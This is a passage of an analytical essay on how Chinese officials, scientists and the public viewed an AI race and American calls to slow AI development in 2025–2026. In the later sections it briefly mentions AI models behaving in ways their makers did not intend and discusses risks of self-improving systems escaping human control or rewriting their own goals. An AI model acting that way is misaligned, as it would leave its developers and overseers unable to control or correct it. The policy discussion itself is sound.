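On the day of Wang's advertisement, Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier and one of the party's top seven leaders, made the year's clearest official statement against racing. He also heads the party's science and technology commission, so he would probably help to run any Chinese effort to race.

Ding (2025) said in *Davos 2025*, his prepared address to the World Economic Forum, that economic globalisation was not a "you lose, I win" game. China Daily (2025) reported that he discussed AI afterwards, in response to questions from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. Ding compared AI to driving on an expressway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He said that China was developing AI mainly to transform its economy and improve people's lives, and would not blindly follow others. He warned that disorderly competition between countries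 would become a "gray rhino", a likely and visible danger that is neglected. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making rules because of its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity.

Translations differ on how firmly Ding refused to race. In Concordia AI's version, China will not engage in "reckless international competition". Geopolitechs translates the adjective as "unrestrained", while the official English account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), uses "excessive". All three leave room for more moderate competition.

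Concordia AI thinks Ding's remarks showed greater concern, because no senior official had called international AI competition a gray rhino before. Leaders rarely use the term for specific risks, and when they applied it to finance, government action tended to go with it. But Ding spoke only a day after R1's release, to a largely foreign audience. Most people thought China was behind, and it had every reason to ask the leading country for restraint and to complain about American controls.

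Chinese officials did not change their tone in their main statements abroad once China seemed to be catching up in AI. In February, Xi Jinping sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris AI summit as his special representative, whereas only a vice-minister had attended the British summit in 2023. Zhang called for international cooperation, and China signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not.

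In July 2025, the United States and China both published plans for AI. The American plan began by saying that the country was in a race for "global dominance". DW, the German broadcaster, found Beijing's Global AI Governance Action Plan less adversarial. This continuity in China's message is fairly good evidence that pride in DeepSeek did not lead Chinese leaders to present AI to the world as a race. It is weaker evidence about their intentions, because calling for cooperation is easy.

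### Whether China is racing

Analysts who doubt that China is racing mostly argue that China and the United States want different things. The technology analyst Selina Xu noted on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, that the AI+ plan sets targets for using AI but never mentions artificial general intelligence. The publication Transformer adds that China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and that the usual Chinese term for general intelligence is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general intelligence.

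On the same podcast, Matt Sheehan argued that a government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would gather its limited supply of advanced chips in one place. It would not tell officials all over the country to use AI in hospitals and factories, as China's government has done. Sheehan does not rule out a secret data centre in western China, but the instructions to officials suggest that the government is not pursuing such a project.

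His argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Hospitals could run DeepSeek on Huawei processors, so the government could pursue both aims to some extent. Still, nobody has produced evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and the reported passport restrictions at DeepSeek have simpler explanations.

The companies are harder to fit into this account. Liang and his researcher Chen Deli both said that DeepSeek's goal was general intelligence, and Sheehan accepts that Liang's beliefs resemble those of OpenAI's Sam Altman. In 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department, and that Zhipu would spend the proceeds of a stock-market listing on pursuing general intelligence. Chinese firms have had far less money than American ones. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising at about $2 billion, while Microsoft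 alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to race in other ways. According to Transformer, these include efficiency and adoption.

So the different-goals argument describes China's government better than its leading laboratories. But a laboratory can pursue general intelligence without seeing its work as part of a national race. Liang explained his ambition in terms of curiosity and original work, not defeating the United States. Chinese companies also had to keep up with one another in a domestic market that Lin calls "brutal", so their speed alone does not show that they were racing American rivals.

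Transformer treats the race as largely an American story, which technology companies promoted to win contracts and avoid regulation. Graham Webster of Stanford University told the publication that he did not see the epic, "messianic" American narrative about general intelligence in most Chinese discussion. This account is convincing when it describes the race to general intelligence as mainly an American idea, but it does not explain the wider rivalry. Chinese leaders have seen themselves as competing with foreigners for technology since the 1950s, and Transformer itself traces American fears of a race to China's 2017 plan.

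The best evidence that Americans exported their story comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended a meeting there where a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it suggests that American talk of dominance may have done more than Chinese pride to weaken the case for caution, as it would if China's story mirrored the American one.

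Other analysts think China's official rhetoric conceals a competitive policy. DW's *China's AI ambitions target US tech dominance* (2025) points to China's 2030 goal and the billions it has spent on AI. Scott Singer told DW that China was "positioning itself rhetorically" as an open and multilateral leader. In RSIS's *The Battle of Narratives* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore university, Tang Meng Kit describes China's technological rise as a "strategic push for global dominance".

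These analysts have good evidence that China is competing in AI, but much less that it has a race narrative. China certainly wants to lead in AI, but "conceal" is too strong a word, since Beijing published that goal in 2017. Tang's examples include sportswear and milk tea, which suggest an ambition to sell abroad more than a plan to win at AI. A government can also spend billions on an industry without telling its people that careful testing means losing a race.

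### Blockade and breakthrough

The more common Chinese story in 2025 was Wang Yi's, of a blockade and a breakthrough. Xinmin Weekly called DeepSeek's approach a *tuwei*, a breakout from encirclement. In *Clash of Great Powers in the Field of Generative AI*, Tse and Ho (2025) told Hong Kong readers that Washington banned chips and a start-up then "turned the tables". In Global Times' *DeepSeek shakes West’s dominance over AI devt, triggering explosion of large models* (2025), Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi An Xin, said that DeepSeek had shaken Western dominance and immediately come under intense cyberattacks.

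In this story, Washington chose to compete and China is only responding, so China does not need to explain why it is racing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that the last three American administrations differed in emphasis but all regarded China as their most important competitor in AI. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where she is deputy director, describes nearly a decade of efforts to "hem in" Chinese technology.

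The blockade story explains the celebration better than a race does. R1 came close to a model that OpenAI had shown four months earlier. People in a race do not usually celebrate being slightly behind, but getting that close despite a blockade is a good reason to celebrate. The story also fits the official calls for cooperation, since one thing China wants from cooperation is an end to the chip controls. It does not require anyone to believe that safety tests help the enemy.

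However, it carries its own danger for AI safety. People who expect Americans to hold China back may see a request for restraint as another attempt to do so. Tang writes that many Chinese see restrictions on their companies as a modern form of foreign oppression. Such an audience would be more skeptical of a safety proposal from Washington, even if Chinese scientists had been asking for much the same thing.

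By 2026 the two stories were harder to separate. Mint's *The brains who powered China's surprising AI leap* reported that some Chinese officials, like Zhou Hongyi, had compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon. Beijing also knew that Washington could stop foreigners from using the best American models, and it was supporting Chinese developers with a national fund and easier stock-market listings. In the first half of the year, nearly half of all equity investment in China went into AI, most of it from government-backed funds. Chinese officials now had reason to hurry both because they worried about what an American model could do and because they worried about losing access to it.

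## 2026: job fears, a quiet public debate and the answer to calls for a slowdown

### DeepSeek after the triumph

Early in 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, which generates realistic video clips. In the United States, a generated clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise alarmed Hollywood. In China, "Seedance 2.0 has been praised to the skies overseas" became a top hashtag, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). Chinese internet users took pride in the foreign praise, much as they had with R1 in January 2025. But Feng Ji, the games producer who had linked DeepSeek to national destiny, warned that intellectual property laws would face "unprecedented challenges".

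DeepSeek released V4 in April. It was unlikely to surprise people as R1 had, because Chinese users now expected good models from the company and could choose among several domestic competitors. In 2025, Xinmin Weekly had praised Liang Wenfeng for working without outside investors, but in 2026 his company held a funding round of about $7.4 billion.

By the summer, state media could cover Chinese AI without focusing on DeepSeek. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an August article for Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) described Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and as one member of a "China team". R1 had been a sensation, but they presented K3 under a heading about "strength at home", as something readers could now expect from their country.

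Liang was less confident. In remarks that leaked in July, he said that China trailed the United States by six to 18 months because it lacked computing power. He had made the same complaint about chips in 2024. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not learn from more advanced American models. Global Times instead cited Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7 per cent difference in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, repeated that figure in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Both kinds of estimate can be true, since the last few per cent may take months to close, but the percentage alone makes the countries look almost level.

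At least one of Liang's researchers, Liu Shengyu, was even gloomier. In September, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, he published a blog post that went viral. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on a chip. He expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months or a year, after which he would have to become a "mecha pilot" directing AI agents. He carried on because he thought other companies would build such models anyway and end his career in the same way, according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

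### Fear for jobs

Many other people in China were worried about their work. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment surveyed about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI regulation and company policy, asking them to rank seven kinds of risk by how much each worried them over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, when it was almost tied with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific", but he takes them seriously because official documents and public discussion changed in the same direction.

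Sheehan traces the change among policymakers to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing driverless taxis. In June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic. Several influential people separately told him that this episode made officials take job losses seriously. He also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, ordering driverless taxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working, but he found no record of it online. Such a strike would help explain why officials reacted so strongly to a brief online quarrel, because the party fears collective action.

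The Wuhan dispute came half a year before R1, so DeepSeek did not start the fear, but it may have helped spread it. Sheehan quotes the writer Poe Zhao, who noticed that Chinese media kept saying people who learned the new tool would get a well-paid job, from DeepSeek in 2025 to OpenClaw, an AI agent that set off a craze in early 2026. "What looks like grassroots tech adoption is closer to grassroots career panic," Zhao writes. That is one person's interpretation, but it fits a country where young people could not find work and many workers were having their pay cut. Some people who hurried through DeepSeek tutorials in February 2025 may have been afraid of falling behind as well as proud.

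The government's documents became blunter about AI's effect on jobs. In September 2024 the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework said that AI was changing "traditional views on employment". A year later the second version said that AI was reducing the value of labour and causing a "significant decline" in demand for traditional kinds of work. Within months of the AI+ plan, a standards body published voluntary guidance on the employment assessments that the plan had requested. In late January 2026, a year after R1, the labour ministry promised new policies on AI and jobs, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete. The five-year plan of March 2026 included a short passage on AI's effect on employment.

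Existing law gave workers some protection. Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which an arbitrator decided that an employer could not dismiss somebody merely because AI could do the job. The employer had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the change as an unforeseeable event that ended the contract. The state news agency Xinhua approved of the decision. Sheehan doubts that this protection will last if competition becomes fiercer, and guesses that officials want to slow layoffs and gain time. They are unlikely to raise payments to people who lose their jobs by much, because Xi Jinping has warned since 2021 against "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy. Official commentaries mostly recommend training instead.

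Officials also worry about public anxiety over AI. During the OpenClaw craze, Science and Technology Daily published an article titled "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It told companies not to exaggerate what their products could do, and platforms to stop frightening people with the idea that anyone who did not use AI would be left behind. This is sensible advice, but it also tells people how much they are allowed to worry. The advice is hard to reconcile with the hopes of the advisers whom Fu calls accelerationist, who see AI as a new engine for the economy.

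### Why so few people object in public

In the United States, trade unions, environmental activists and parents' groups campaign against AI companies. China has very little of this, even though many people fear for their jobs. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG suggests that most Chinese people like the technology. In China, 69 per cent of respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. The New York Times reports that other polls have found similar differences.

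A gap that large, repeated in several polls, is probably real. But respondents were weighing benefits against risks, so someone who enjoys free medical advice from a chatbot could say the benefits are greater and still fear losing their job. A single survey round also cannot show whether DeepSeek made anyone more hopeful. That would require a comparable figure from before 2025, which the articles citing KPMG's figure do not give.

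People have good reasons to be optimistic. Most leading Chinese chatbots are free, and companies have built AI into the apps people use for maps, shopping and food. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times that people find these tools useful, while unemployment and inequality still seem remote. Many also remember how technology changed their lives. The writer Afra Wang describes her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now often shops online. Sheehan notes that China's output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. He thinks officials ignored job losses for so long because they assumed growth would take care of them, as it had before.

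Pride in national champions adds to the optimism. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* argues that Chinese people see the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes who defend the country's pride and destiny. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke in 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, it reminded people of the Opium Wars. This pride helps explain the cheering for Seedance, but it doesn't explain the lack of opposition well. Baidu was also a national champion, yet people in Wuhan were furious with it when they thought its cars would take drivers' jobs.

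In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an essay for the American website Lawfare, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quiet public debate to "control, not consent". Since Xi took power in 2012, the authorities have crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People who lose their jobs to AI can complain online but have no independent union or campaign group to join. Censors have removed articles calling on the government to allow foreign AI tools, expressing concern about China becoming an "AI island", or predicting that creative work would get worse. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later criticised plans for a national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The New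 York Times reports that censors have also removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

Wang's argument explains well why China has no organised opposition. It explains the survey less well, because punishing Lao shows what happens to critics, not how many people agree with them. Wang could reply that control can produce consent, because people who rarely read the case against AI may sincerely approve of it. Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government to keep the models harmless. Comparing China with another fast-growing country that has a freer press would test her argument better than comparing it with the United States, where people have less to gain from rapid growth.

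Her examples also concern surveillance, foreign tools and creative work, not the danger of losing control of AI. Andrew Yao and other scientists had publicly warned of that danger without losing their positions, and Wang agrees that officials tolerate some criticism when people present it as responsible governance. In *China is scared of AI*, the China analyst Chan (2026) explains the quiet about catastrophe differently. He writes that Chinese companies have so little computing power, and progress so slowly, that they think the moment when AI improves itself beyond human control is far away. Policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about fake videos of leaders, forbidden remarks about Taiwan and chatbots that make people dependent on them.

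Usefulness and memories of growth probably explain most of the approval, and control explains why the remaining discontent stays scattered. Pride makes people enjoy Chinese successes, but it seems to have contributed less to critics' silence than these other factors.

### The reply to Amodei

In June and July 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models behaved in ways their makers had not intended, people in the American AI industry began to call for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said that safety might require it. Chinese newspapers reported this, but the Chinese government did not comment.

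According to Chen and Gu, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI so that it increases humanity's well-being. China was also promoting a new international organisation for AI cooperation, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed at the conference a year earlier. Beijing therefore already had its own development-focused plan for governing AI when Americans asked it to consider slowing down.

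On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the leading companies should slow the development of the most capable models. But he wrote that America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian countries allowed, and named the Chinese Communist Party as the chief rival. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones.

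The Chinese foreign ministry responded within days, calling the essay "fearmongering". Global Times called it a "Cold War script" that disguised an attempt to contain China as concern for safety. China Daily criticised the American habit of treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) points out that these replies were overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China and said little about pacing AI development. This is to be expected, since the party always responds first to attacks on itself. The replies are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal without the chip controls.

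The Washington Post also cited an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who repeated his April 2025 complaint about foreign restrictions on technology. But a magazine run by the internet regulator published the article on the same day as Amodei's essay, so Chen cannot have been replying to him. In Lee (2026), *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the American analyst Channing Lee treats the article as the best guide to what worries the security services. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing down.

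Lee concludes that Chinese officials argue about control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to keep control of information, while the economic planners and the industry ministry want companies to adopt AI quickly. This contrast usefully corrects the idea that the two countries are having the same debate, but it is too simple in places, as Lee admits, because the internet regulator also supervises the standards body that writes China's framework on AI safety.

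In the same week as the quarrel over Amodei's essay, the Cyberspace Administration of China's standards body published a third version of that framework, which was more specific about severe risks. It added the dangers of autonomous agents, cyberattacks by the most powerful models, and systems that might learn to improve themselves. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assumed. The document shows that they recognise some of the same risks, but not that they agree on slowing down. Beijing had also confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a national AI law that had stalled the year before.

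### Scepticism among the experts

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. A few influential people in Chinese AI policy privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about severe risks and interested in pacing as one response. Nobody can check these remarks, but they are worth knowing about because they would have been awkward to make in public while the foreign ministry was attacking the idea.

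Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected expert opinions for Global Times on the American argument between technology leaders who wanted a slowdown and politicians who opposed one. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Plenty of Americans would share his doubts about feasibility. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought the warnings gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming lead.

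The clearest statements by Chinese scientists came in early December, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. By then, Amodei had published another essay proposing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement, and Altman had written that OpenAI had slowed its internal work, putting it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarises the South China Morning Post's account of the reaction. Gao Wen, a co-author of the 2021 paper on the dangers of self-improving AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold AI back over any single worry.

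Gao is a useful case because his views were on record before R1. In Hong Kong he still wanted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. He held the same specific fear as in 2021, along with a strong preference for development. National pride does not seem to have silenced him, though his record cannot show what happened to other scientists.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and the market should set the pace, not "powerful figures with vested interests", in the words of the newspaper's summary. He compared AI with civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who had signed the 2023 warning about extinction with Yao, chaired the session. He cautioned that companies might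 not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. That is a problem for Gao's position, because it would make a rule against systems that exceed their design hard to enforce.

### Pride, distrust and being behind

Distrust of American motives was the most common reason in these public replies. The foreign ministry, the two state newspapers, Ma, Li and Gong all relied on it to some degree. Gao argued mainly from the value of development. None said China should refuse because its achievements had made it too strong to need advice.

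Pride appears less directly, as a reason for the distrust. Qi's article attributes the whole American debate to anxiety that China is catching up, which makes any call for restraint look self-interested. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a basic part of national sovereignty and does not want to risk its progress. This is Su's description of the government's thinking, not an official statement, but it comes closest to an argument based on national standing.

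Some of the angriest distrust came from people who build AI. In the blog post about his own future, Liu Shengyu wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. He said he stayed at DeepSeek because it gave powerful AI to everyone. According to ChinaTalk, comments on the post and on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Well-known outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, published sympathetic articles. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Here pride in DeepSeek's openness did go with hatred of a rival, and both made it harder for people to take Amodei's warnings seriously.

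According to ChinaTalk, Chinese analysts underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, its writer told a well-travelled Chinese attendee that Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI because he believed in democracy. The man could hardly believe that this was his only reason. The suspicion is therefore partly mistaken about motives but reasonable about effects, because Amodei's plan would have restricted Chinese companies whatever his reasons.

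Public statements that China is behind are harder to find, probably because the gap is embarrassing to admit. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that officials publicly insist they do not want American chips, while analysts admit privately that Chinese AI firms would suffer badly without them. The same analysts expect that if American politicians slow down their own companies, those politicians will take matching steps against Chinese ones to avoid being accused of handing China a victory. Chinese manufacturers that sell parts for American data centres would also lose money if fewer were built. Chan adds that companies trying to narrow a gap have little reason to slow down for a crisis they think is distant.

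This weakness probably matters more than the number of public replies suggests, and it helps to explain the distrust. A general slowdown would leave each country roughly where it stood, which would benefit the country in the lead. Su said Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. Had China been ahead, it might have suspected Amodei less, or shared his reasons for wanting to protect a lead.

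### The dialogue with Washington

The Chinese and US governments kept talking during the press debate. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, they agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails". Xi visited Washington in late September, and the White House announced a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet next by November. During the visit, Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control.

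Trump and the Chinese leader both rejected a slowdown, but agreed that they should warn each other if something went wrong. Trump wanted to outpace China, and the Chinese leader wanted to catch up. Trump had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before the talks he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

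The agreement was thin. Kaiser Kuo, in Sinica Podcast's *The Fever Broken — for Now*, joked that the incident channel might be no more than the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng exchanging mobile numbers. Kuo was still encouraged that the two sides used more of the same words about AI safety than a year earlier. Sheehan heard a rumour that He Lifeng was personally worried about AI and employment and had commissioned a study of the subject, but he warns readers to treat the rumour with great caution.

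In early December the status of both arrangements was unclear. Bessent and He apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI when Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke suggested that the two governments start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report to the other.
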